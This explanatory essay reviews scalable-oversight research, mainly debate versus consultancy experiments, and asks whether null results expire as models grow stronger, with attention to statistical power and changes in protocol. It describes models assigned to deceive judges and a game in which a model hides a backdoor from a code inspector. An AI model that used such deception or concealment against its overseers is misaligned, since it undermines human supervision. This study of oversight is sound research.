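# When failed tests of AI oversight and interpretability methods stop applying to stronger models

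## What does a null result show, and what would it mean for it to expire?

Developers train and check AI systems largely by having people, or other AI systems, judge what they produce. The feedback is only as good as the judge's ability to tell good work from bad, and judges lose that ability on tasks they could not do themselves. Scalable oversight is the search for ways a weaker supervisor can accurately supervise a stronger system. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot say what is wrong with the report, so cannot give the feedback that would improve it.

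Interpretability researchers address the same worry by studying a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They look for signs of what the network represents and why it answered as it did. A working method could help an auditor catch a model that gives acceptable answers for bad reasons.

Researchers have to test oversight and interpretability methods on the models they have, which are often much weaker than the ones the methods are meant for. Some tests produce a null result, meaning that they find no reliable benefit over a simpler baseline. A few methods that failed in this way later seemed to work, and their defenders commonly say that the models in the early tests were too weak. On that view, the null result in effect expired once models were strong enough. This explanation is sometimes correct, but defenders of any failed method can use it, because a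 stronger model is nearly always on the way.

### Debate, consultancy and the judge

Much of the experimental evidence concerns debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge (a person or a weaker model) reads the exchange and picks an answer. In game theory, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player gains by changing strategy alone. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that at every equilibrium of debate, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

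Experimenters usually test whether the second debater adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In most experiments the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use has much the same structure, since one model argues for its answer and a person decides whether to accept it. In a simpler baseline, the judge answers alone.

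*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. One question asks what showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot. The right answer is that he had no idea he would count as a celebrity at the Kudos Room, a bar. The wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at the banquet where he received a gold watch. In a debate on this question, one side could quote the scene where a woman at the bar notices his space pin and he is disconcerted. The other could quote his wish for something more tangible than a watch. A judge who has not read the story must decide from such quotations, and in a consultancy would hear only one side. Hiding the story creates an information asymmetry, which stands in for researchers' real concern, a capability gap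 between the model and its supervisor.

### The gain of a method

The gain of a method is the judge's accuracy with the method minus the judge's accuracy with the baseline. If judges choose correctly 65% of the time after a debate and 60% after a consultancy, debate has a gain of five percentage points. Since the gain depends on several things at once, it helps to write it as a function:

G(m, j, t, x) = A_method(m, j, t, x) − A_baseline(m, j, t, x)

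Here A is the judge's accuracy, m is the capability of the supervised model, j is the capability of the judge, t is the training and prompting both received, and x is the task. The protocol's rules, such as who chooses the sides, determine the function A. An experiment with one model, one judge and one set of questions measures G at a single point, and a null result means that G was indistinguishable from zero at that point. The same notation works for interpretability if the judge is an auditor and the baseline is what the auditor could find out with fewer resources.

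*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows how much the measured gain from debate can depend on the judge and its prompt, even when the debating models stay the same. One model proposed solutions to programming-contest problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker judge ruled on whether it was correct. When a stronger judge read the same transcripts, the gain of debate over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033 on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. The debate score barely changed (0.833 to 0.837), but the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 because the stronger judge needed less help. A simpler prompt for the weaker judge also roughly halved the gain, again mostly by raising the consultancy score. With a quarter of the 976 problems,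 a gain of 0.033 would probably have looked like a null result.

A result can also reverse with stronger models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with *disagreement resolution*, a cooperative alternative in which the models work step by step towards a consensus. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger judges.

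The baseline needs checking as m grows because its accuracy can fall. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. If that holds generally, debate's gain over consultancy will grow with stronger models even where debate itself doesn't improve. A judge answering alone doesn't get worse when the models advising other judges improve, so a gain over that baseline is harder to achieve but easier to interpret.

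Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using judge accuracy as the measure of oversight. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose the correct side over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would get excellent accuracy while providing no oversight. They prefer to measure how much better an agent scores by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The objection is sound, and it limits what G can show. G measures how much a protocol helps a judge today, with models that mostly behave well, and doesn't measure whether training under that protocol would make a model honest.

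The shape of G along the capability axis is largely conjecture. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) rates models on both general ability and skill at particular oversight games, using the Elo system from chess. In its model, skill stays at a floor E₁ until general ability g reaches a threshold g₁, then rises along the line E₁ + α(g − g₁), and levels off at E₂ once g passes a second threshold g₂. In one test, language models wrote programs to play a toy counting game, and the results roughly followed this pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

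If the pattern is right, three null results from three models, each a little better than the last, may all lie on the floor. In that case we can't infer from them what happens above g₁, because a useless method would produce the same flat line. However, Engels and colleagues plot each player's skill separately, whereas the gain depends on the model and the judge together, and could in principle rise and then fall as judges improve. Elasky and colleagues compared only two judges on their programming transcripts, and saw only a fall.

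### Four readings of a null result

If a study reports that debate gave judges no benefit over the baseline, one possible explanation is that debate never works. G would then be near zero for every model, however capable, perhaps because judges cannot tell from a transcript which side is right. One experiment cannot establish this, because it measures G at only one level of capability.

The method may also fail only below some level of capability. G is then near zero up to a threshold and positive above it, so the same test with a strong enough model should show a gain. This reading gives the most definite prediction of them all, provided that someone specifies the threshold.

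A null result may also come from the protocol or the task. Parrish and colleagues write that their own null result "may be specific to the chosen task set-up". Their writers argued for the two answers independently, so neither argument responded to the other. People wrote all the arguments, so a weak model can't explain the result. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models because developers mostly fine-tune them to answer questions directly. Their results also depended heavily on the task. Debate beat the unaided judge when the judge could not see the source article, but had a small advantage or none on most other tasks.

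Finally, the study may have been too small. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that is really there. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, written for clinical researchers, give the usual approximation for comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂ with mean p̄. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of observations needed in each arm is

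n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

If baseline accuracy is 60% and accuracy under debate is 65%, then p̄ is 0.625, the bracket is about 1.918, and its square is 3.677. Dividing by 0.05² gives about 1,470 judgements per arm, or 2,940 in all. By the same formula, a study with 200 judgements per arm would detect this five-point gain only about 18% of the time, and would report a null result the other 82% of the time even though the method works.

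| True rise in judge accuracy | Judgements needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 60% to 62.5% | about 5,960 |
| 60% to 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% to 70% | about 360 |
| 60% to 80% | about 80 |

These figures assume independent judgements. Reading-comprehension tests usually ask several questions about each passage, and a judge who misunderstands a passage may get them all wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one benchmark. Using the same questions in both arms reduces the standard error, because the analyst can compare the arms question by question. In Miller's worked example, this pairing removes a third of the variance when the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5.

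Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions for each of nine tasks. A comparison of two independent groups of 128 judgements could reliably detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to about 76%, but not a much smaller one. Pooling similar tasks, as they did for their confidence intervals, makes smaller gains detectable, but a null result on any single task of that size is weak evidence against a five-point gain. Elasky and colleagues handle this problem well. Debate's gain was 0.014 and −0.002 on two of their five pairings of debater and judge, and they calculated that the tests could reliably detect only gains above about 0.033 and 0.046. They concluded that debate had no gain larger than three to five points on those pairings, which is a more modest claim than "no effect".

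Small studies also tend to exaggerate the size of any significant difference they find, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. An early success may therefore seem to fade in later, larger studies even though the models haven't changed.

### The argument from weak models

A defender who blames the model relies on the capability-indexed reading of the null, on which it holds only for models about as capable as those in the test. To get from there to the claim that the method will work later takes four premises:

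1. The method works by using a certain ability of the model, such as finding the flaw in an opponent's argument.
2. The model in the failed test lacked that ability.
3. Later models will have it.
4. Nothing else prevents the method from working.

The argument is reasonable, and the AI company Anthropic put forward a version of it in 2023 when it stated that some safety methods need large models. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives it the best general support, showing that researchers kept citing the failures of old language models as though current ones shared them. BERT, a model from 2018, did slightly worse than chance on one test of commonsense reasoning, while the later DeBERTa, which researchers could have studied with nearly the same tools, reached 96%. But Bowman's cases concern what a model can do, so a new model with the ability is enough to show that the old failure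 no longer applies. For an oversight method, a model must have the ability and that ability must also help the judge, so the argument depends on its first and last premises in a way that Bowman's examples did not.

To show that the method uses a given ability, researchers should check whether the gain varies with that ability among existing models. A plausible explanation is not enough. In one of the games Engels and colleagues studied, a model hides a backdoor in a program and a second model inspects the code. More capable models won more often as attackers because they more often wrote backdoors that worked. Better concealment would have been a plausible explanation, but a working backdoor from a stronger model was no more likely to get past the inspector.

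Showing that the tested model lacked the ability requires measuring that ability separately from the method. The measurement also requires serious elicitation, which means using whatever prompting, tools or training bring out the model's best performance. Without a separate measurement, the argument is circular, because the only evidence that the model was weak is the failure that its weakness is supposed to explain.

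The claim that later models will have the ability is partly a forecast, and it should name a level of capability, because a forecast about "stronger models" in general can never be proved wrong. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that experimenters can use only existing models, and that trends extrapolated beyond them carry no guarantee. For null results from several years ago, though, the later models now exist. Anyone with access can test them, but people seldom do. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 recent evaluations of generative AI and found that only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor model. Iacono picked the 40 for variety, so the count doesn't estimate how common reruns are across the field.

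The premise that nothing else stands in the way is the hardest to support, because it rules out every other obstacle. Researchers can check it by supplying the missing ability another way, for instance by putting skilled people in the model's place. If judges still do no better, a stronger model probably won't make that version of the protocol work. The obstacle may also lie with the judge. Elasky and colleagues saw some judges largely stop checking solutions for themselves once a critic had spoken, and a better critic would not necessarily change that.

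Even if each of the four premises is well supported, they may not all be true. If they were independent and each 80% likely, all four would be true with a probability of about 41%.

### Expired, narrowed or overturned

Saying that a result expires is slightly misleading. Iacono contrasts the claim that GPT-4o scored 68% on a test in September 2024 with the claim that large language models score 68% on it. The first claim will remain true even if the second becomes false within months.

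An expired result is a finding that reverses when researchers run the same test with more capable models. In the gain function, they change m or j and hold the task, the training and the protocol fixed. Training makes this strict condition awkward to apply, because fine-tuning a model to debate makes it a better debater without making it more capable in general. If the gain appears only after such fine-tuning, the earlier null result may be due as much to the lack of fine-tuning as to the model's capability.

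A narrowed result still holds, but for fewer tasks or conditions than its authors or readers first supposed. Positive results can be narrowed too. The finding that debate beats an unaided judge came from a reading task in which the judge couldn't see the text. Kenton and colleagues confirmed it for tasks of that kind but found mixed results elsewhere.

If researchers get a different answer by changing the protocol, the task or the training, the change in design has overturned the earlier conclusion, and the models' capability may have played no part. Published comparisons seldom separate the effects of design and capability cleanly. Elasky and colleagues found clear gains for debate on three of five pairings even though the judge could see the whole problem, the kind of setting in which Kenton and colleagues had found little or no gain. But they also used newer models, different tasks and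 a critic that was free to agree with the proposed answer, and they do not claim to reconcile the two sets of results. Citing the two studies as a case of expiry therefore credits the newer models with a difference that the freer critic or the choice of tasks may have caused.

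## Did stronger debaters reverse the early failures of debate?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran six experiments on debate with questions from QuALITY, a dataset of long stories and multiple-choice questions about them. The first two experiments found no benefit. By 2024, two groups were reporting that debate helped judges, and that it helped them more as the debaters got better. Stronger models could explain the change in results, but the experimenters also changed the rules, the judges and the baseline.

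### Paid writers and timed judges

For the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers. Each writer read the whole story, argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, and attached one to three short extracts as evidence. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, so those assigned a wrong answer had a reason to mislead. The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They could open the full story for only 90 seconds.

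Judges worked under three conditions in turn: the story alone, the story with extracts, and the story with both extracts and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the extracts and no arguments. They may have barely read the arguments. The median judge spent 54 seconds with only the extracts and 57 seconds with the arguments as well, and three seconds is too short to read two paragraphs. Judges must have skipped much of the argument or read less of the story to make time for it. In a follow-up survey, people who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them.

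The obvious complaint about the earlier debates was that the debaters had not responded to each other's arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also took more care over the judges, trying out 32 freelancers, keeping the better half, and giving each of them up to five minutes per judgement.

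Judges who saw only the story and the extracts chose correctly 74.8% of the time. Accuracy was 72.8% when they also read the opening arguments and 72.2% when they read the rebuttals too, but the drop was not statistically significant. The experimenters then changed the payments so that abstaining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Under those terms, judges who had read both rounds gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, the same ratio as judges who had read no arguments.

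People wrote the rebuttals too, so weak models can't explain this null result either. Weak debaters might explain both null results, since freelance writers are not trained advocates. But two members of the team rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10, and the average was above 7.

Both experiments were also a harder test of debate than the later ones. Judges in the main comparison already had extracts that rival writers had picked for each answer, so it measured only what arguments add to evidence from both sides.

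### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

A largely different team, which also included Samuel Bowman from the first two experiments, then redesigned the protocol. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used 19 human debaters, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The judges, also human, saw only the arguments and the short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal from the story. In an average debate, those quotations came to 3.5% of the text. The judges could take as long as they liked, question the debaters, and ask for another round whenever they were unconvinced.

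When skilled people argued, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a significant difference (p = 0.04). The experimenters also ran both protocols with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, in place of the people. Judges were then right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so debate no longer detectably helped.

Michael and colleagues name three differences from the 2022 experiments that may explain their positive result. Debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked exposure in the next round. Judges could ask questions. Judges also couldn't see the story, so they had to rely on the debate, whereas a judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the arguments. None of these differences concerns the debaters' skill, which also increased. The experimenters changed all of this together, so it is unclear how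 much each change contributed.

They also changed the baseline to a consultancy in which the judge saw only the quotations that suited one side. They did not include a condition in which judges saw quotations for both answers but no arguments, the baseline that Parrish and colleagues had found so hard to beat. Their positive result is therefore compatible with the earlier null result, because debate may beat a single consultant even if it does not beat a good selection of quotations.

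The null result with GPT-4 is also somewhat doubtful because the experiment was small. If the judgements are independent, the 95% confidence interval for debate's gain over consultancy runs from about -15 to +10 points. The result is therefore consistent with a gain as large as the ten points the same paper reports for debate between people. The difference between people and GPT-4 is uncertain too, at 12 points with a standard error of about 8. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because several questions came from each story and the conditions did not all run at the same time.

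Still, there is good evidence, independent of the judges' accuracy, that GPT-4 was a poor debater. The model used less than half as much of its quotation allowance as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it worse at engaging with its opponent, at 1.6 against 2.5 on a five-point scale. A defender of debate needs separate measurements like these before blaming the model.

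GPT-4 was also a poor liar. When it advised judges to choose the wrong answer, it deceived them only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. When it argued for the right answer, judges believed it only 74% of the time, perhaps because they could never be sure they hadn't missed a lie. So one reason debate had no advantage with GPT-4 is that a single GPT-4 adviser was not yet good at deceiving judges.

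Michael and colleagues examined the debates and consultancies in which people had argued and the judge had chosen wrongly, to find out what better debaters might change. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not used the evidence in the story well. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A more skilled honest debater would misuse evidence less often, while a more skilled dishonest consultant would keep the decisive evidence from the judge more often. They therefore expected judges to do better with debate and worse with consultancy as AI systems improved.

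The forecast was useful because it could have turned out wrong, but the evidence for it was thin. The percentages came from about 25 failed debates and 25 failed consultancies. When people replaced GPT-4 as debaters and consultants, judge accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Both changes fit the forecast, but neither was statistically significant. The authors also acknowledged that better dishonest debaters might find strategies that their own debaters had missed.

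### Training at Anthropic

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to train debaters to be more skilled. Debater and judge both started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, then the company's main model. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had stalled because models ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so he settled for a single argument from each debater, written without seeing the other's. The judge could not see the story, but software checked the debaters' quotations against it, and the judge was told to trust only those that matched.

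The debaters were trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs like those that score well and less likely to produce outputs like those that score badly. Each argument's score was the gap between the judge's ratings of the two answers, positive for the winning argument and negative for the losing one. The judge learned from the correct answers to the training questions.

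On 500 questions that neither model had trained on, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that trained on the same questions without arguments stayed at about 67%. Debate's advantage over the unaided judge grew from about 6 points to nearly 11. The debate figures pool debates by the whole range of debaters, so the improvement came from the judge.

Training made the debaters more convincing, and so did generating several arguments and keeping the best. If debate works as its proponents hope, judges should be more accurate when both debaters are strong than when both are weak, but Radhakrishnan saw no strong effect of this kind. He doubted that this result counted heavily against debate, and thought it "more likely downstream of the capability levels of current models". The experiment could not test that explanation because every debater used Claude 2.

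### More persuasive models

The strongest evidence that better debaters help came a few months later, in Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They kept the hidden story and the consultancy baseline but used models for all the arguing. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo with *best-of-16* sampling, in which the model wrote 16 candidates for every argument and another copy picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debates ran for exactly three rounds, so a judge could not stop too soon, as judges had in a quarter of the failed debates between people. Software again marked which quotations were genuine. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit, so that debate could not do better just because the judge had more to read.

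With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy was 76% after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help. With 21 human judges, whom the team had screened for agreement with each other and for the quality of their explanations, the figures were 88%, 78% and 60%. The human judges made 953 judgements in the main test, but these covered only 47 questions, and their 60% accuracy without help comes from a separate batch of 24 questions.

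The model judge's 22-point gain is much weaker evidence for debate than its size suggests. Since the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%. The model judge's 54% is barely better, and a judge could get it by agreeing with, for example, 96% of the consultants who were right and 88% of those who were wrong. The gain therefore mostly reflects how readily GPT-4-Turbo accepted an argument when it saw only one side. The safer figure is the ten-point gain for human judges, which equals the gain in 2023, when the debaters were people.

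To see whether skill mattered, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament. They built 20 debaters from four models, using different amounts of sampling and revision, and rated them on the Elo system by how often they persuaded the judge. A difference in ratings translates into an expected win rate:

P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Here E₁ and E₂ are the two debaters' ratings. A debater 200 points ahead of its opponent should win about 76% of the time. Calculating the ratings doesn't require knowing which answer is correct, so overseers could rate debaters even on questions that nobody knows how to answer.

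Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for better debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other on a new set of questions, the judge was more accurate with higher-rated models. A debater's rating depended more on the underlying model than on sampling or revision. Consultants, by contrast, misled the judge more often as they became more persuasive.

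Michael and colleagues had forecast this result, and the failures also looked similar to earlier ones. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

The trend also held, though less closely, for human judges. In one additional test, they were less accurate when judging debates by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 than debates by any of the GPT-4 debaters. But the two weaker debaters gave very similar results, even though they were 139 points apart in the model judge's ratings, which suggests that models and people are persuaded by somewhat different things.

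### The same GPT-4, a different result

Khan and colleagues' pilot experiments make it doubtful that the 2023 null result stopped applying because models got stronger, although their main test did use a newer model. Before that test, they spent weeks trying out prompts, models and word limits on human judges. The first trial began on 9 November 2023, the month in which Michael and colleagues published the null result. It used GPT-4-32k, the same model (by name, at least) that had shown no benefit in Michael and colleagues' study, without best-of-16 sampling or other optimisation.

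Debate beat consultancy in that trial and in every later trial that compared the two. Across the GPT-4 trials, human judges of debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time, compared with the 78% that Michael and colleagues had found.

A stronger model cannot have caused that reversal, because no stronger model was used. The likelier causes are the fixed number of rounds, better prompts, more selective recruitment of judges, and chance. The team had also not yet equalised transcript length in the pilot, so two debaters could give the judge twice as much text as one consultant, which may account for some of debate's advantage. The team first controlled for length in its sixth trial, which used GPT-4-Turbo, and debate still outperformed consultancy.

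So the early GPT-4 result was due at least partly to the study's design and small sample. Capability also mattered. Khan and colleagues' weaker debaters helped their judges less, and Michael and colleagues had shown that GPT-4 argued badly under their rules. A better protocol seems to have made debate useful with the model available in 2023, and stronger debaters then made it more useful.

### A small model after self-play

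Radhakrishnan's null result concerned a different question, whether training debaters to win makes judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that it does. They describe the Anthropic experiment as the only earlier attempt to train debaters for oversight. They used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, which suggests that the debating model's capability was not the obstacle in the earlier experiment.

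Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate transcripts from human debaters in the 2023 experiment and from Khan and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters. It then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and each received a score r, the average confidence the judge ended up with after that speech. The team converted the two scores into a probability that the first speech is the better one:

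P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂)))

The constant γ determines how much a difference in scores counts, and the team set it to 7 for debate. If one speech left the judge 70% confident and the other left it 50% confident, the formula gives the first an 80% chance of being better. The team then trained the model to move its own preference between the two speeches towards that figure, using a variant of direct preference optimisation, a common way of training models on comparisons. The debaters never learned which answers were correct.

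Training raised the model's expected win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. On 433 questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned by imitation (p < 10⁻⁶). The fully trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. Training consultants with the same method made them more convincing but did not make their judge more accurate. In the trained consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in their first speeches.

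Arnesen and colleagues also corrected the judge's tendency to agree with whoever was speaking, by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on verdicts that people had given in the two earlier projects. They then compared debate with stronger baselines. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with ordinary consultancy. When it read two consultancies together, one for each answer, it was right 75% of the time. Those consultants never saw each other's arguments, so rebuttal can have added only a little to the judge's accuracy in debate.

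So a larger debater did not produce the link that was missing at Anthropic. Training is the natural explanation, but the small model picked up some of the skill of stronger debaters by imitating their transcripts. The judge's capability may also have mattered, since the judge was GPT-4-Turbo instead of Claude 2, and a better judge may notice improvements in argument that a weaker one misses.

The two findings may not conflict. Radhakrishnan reported no strong effect, which doesn't rule out a four-point effect. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed on a graph.

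### What changed besides the debaters

Judges' accuracy after AI debates varies less across studies than one would expect from the studies' conclusions.

| Who argued | Who judged | Baseline | Accuracy with baseline | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers (Parrish and colleagues, two turns) | 16 screened freelancers | Extracts without arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Skilled people (Michael and colleagues) | People | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
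| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Consultancy | 80% | 78% |
| Claude 2, trained (Radhakrishnan) | Claude 2, trained | No help | 67% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | Consultancy | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 21 screened people | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained (Arnesen and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo, trained | Consultancy | 68% | 77% |

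In four of the five rows with AI debaters, judges were 76% to 78% accurate after a debate. This similarity is partly coincidence, since the questions and judges differ. The gains in those four rows range from −2 to +22 points, almost entirely because the baselines differ, so the gains alone greatly overstate how much debate improved between 2023 and 2024. Accuracy after debate clearly rose only among human judges, from 78% with GPT-4 to 88% with GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues' pilots had already reached that level with the older model.

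The baseline matters most for the 2022 null results. Khan and colleagues came close to repeating those experiments with models in a side experiment, where debaters gave the judge only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo judged least accurately with arguments alone and most accurately with quotations alone, because adding arguments gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. Parrish and colleagues had also found that people judged less accurately when arguments were added to extracts. Against the 2022 baseline of extracts without arguments, one of the best-known successes for debate would have been another null result, at least with a model as judge. Nobody in this series ran the comparison with human judges and strong AI debaters.

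The early failures and the later successes are mostly compatible. Judges who cannot read the story do better when they get evidence for both answers than when a single adviser controls what they see. Competition between debaters is one way to bring out that evidence, and more skilled debaters choose better evidence. Parrish and colleagues found that debaters' arguments did not help judges who already had the evidence, and the later experiments did not overturn that finding.

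All six experiments used reading comprehension, and the four that found some benefit all hid the story from the judge, which leaves open what happens when the judge can see everything the debaters see. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* offers some support for debate from another subject. It tested people who held mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change, and found that these judges were 4 to 10% more accurate after hearing two opposed AI advisers than after hearing one.

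Stronger debaters only partly explain why debate began to succeed where it had failed. The first of the three reversals below involved no models. In the second, the result changed before the model did. In the third, the later debater was a small open model.

| | 2022 nulls → success with human debaters | GPT-4 null → success with AI debaters | No strong link between skill and accuracy → a four-point rise |
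|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | Parrish and colleagues → Michael and colleagues | Michael and colleagues → Khan and colleagues | Radhakrishnan → Arnesen and colleagues |
| Debater skill | Freelance writers → mostly competitive debaters | Poor use of quotations → best of 16 arguments | Rose with training in both |
| Model | None in either | GPT-4-32k → GPT-4-Turbo, though the first pilot still used GPT-4-32k | Claude 2 → Llama 3 8B |
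| Training of debaters | None in either | None for debate in either | Reinforcement learning → imitation of earlier debates, then self-play |
| Story | Open for a limited time → hidden | Hidden in both | Hidden in both |
| Quotations | In debate and baseline alike → baseline has one side's only | From the story in both; software marks the genuine ones in the later study | Verified in both |
| Judge | Timed and silent → untimed, may ask questions | People → screened people, and models | Claude 2, trained on correct answers → GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts |
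| Baseline | Extracts without arguments → consultancy | Consultancy in both, with equal length in the later study | Weaker debaters in both |

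## Whose capability decides whether debate helps?

When only the debaters have read a story, they are useful however capable the judge is. When the judge can see everything they see, debaters can help only by working out something the judge would have missed. Debate's value should then depend on the debaters' ability, the judge's ability, or the difference between the two. If only the debaters' ability matters, a null result should become positive once models improve. If the difference matters, it will become positive only if debaters improve faster than judges. And if the judge is too weak to follow the argument, better debaters may never help.

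The experiments below hid no text in their main comparisons, and used models as they were, without training them to debate.

### One debater and four judges

Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in their study, as the debater. Debate beat consultancy on all five text-only tasks that had no article hidden from the judge, including graduate-level science, school mathematics and formal logic. However, the researchers thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline. Debate compared less favourably with having the judge answer the question directly, and the results varied from judge to judge.

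| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, a small open model | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Pro 1.5 judging copies of itself is a poor test of supervising a stronger model. If so, debate helps judges of intermediate capability, but the evidence for this is thin. Only one of four judges improved, and a standard correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125. GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 were also about equally good judges overall, so the difference in how debate affected them may well be chance.

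The team then compared five debaters (four models, one in two versions). Each debater wrote single opening arguments, and the team gave it an Elo rating for persuasiveness. Higher-rated debaters made the judge more accurate on tasks with a hidden article but barely changed its accuracy on the other tasks. The main judge, Pro 1.5, was at least as capable as every debater and so had little to learn from them. That is unlikely to explain the flat result on the other tasks, though, because the result was broadly similar with Pro 1.0 as the judge.

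Much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from the rules. When Kenton and colleagues counted only the cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself, debate no longer beat consultancy on the tasks without a hidden article. The strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and the weaker judges did worse with debate. The model chose correctly on 84% of these questions, so a judge that trusted the consultant would usually be right. In a debate, the same judge also heard an opponent who had to attack the model's answer even when it was correct.

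### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap by letting the critic agree with the proposed solution. The critic is a copy of the proposer, the model that wrote the solution. Both write a speech in each of two rounds, without seeing the other's speech for that round, and then the weaker judge rules. The consultancy baseline differs only in having no critic, so debate's gain over it measures what the critic adds.

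Besides the programming problems, the team used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The table shows results for all five pairings of debater and judge. The solve rate is the share of problems a model solves unaided. The critic's score measures how well the critic tells right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge's score measures how well the judge does so when it sees only the problem and the solution. Both scores follow from the team's published error rates and, like the gains, are on the macro-F1 scale.

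| Debater and judge | Task | Solve rates | Critic's score | Judge's score alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.86 | 0.66 | +0.140 (p < 0.001) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.74 | +0.140 (p < 0.001) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.74 | 0.62 | +0.157 (p = 0.003) |
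| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.79 | +0.014 (p = 0.23) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.002 (p = 0.93) |

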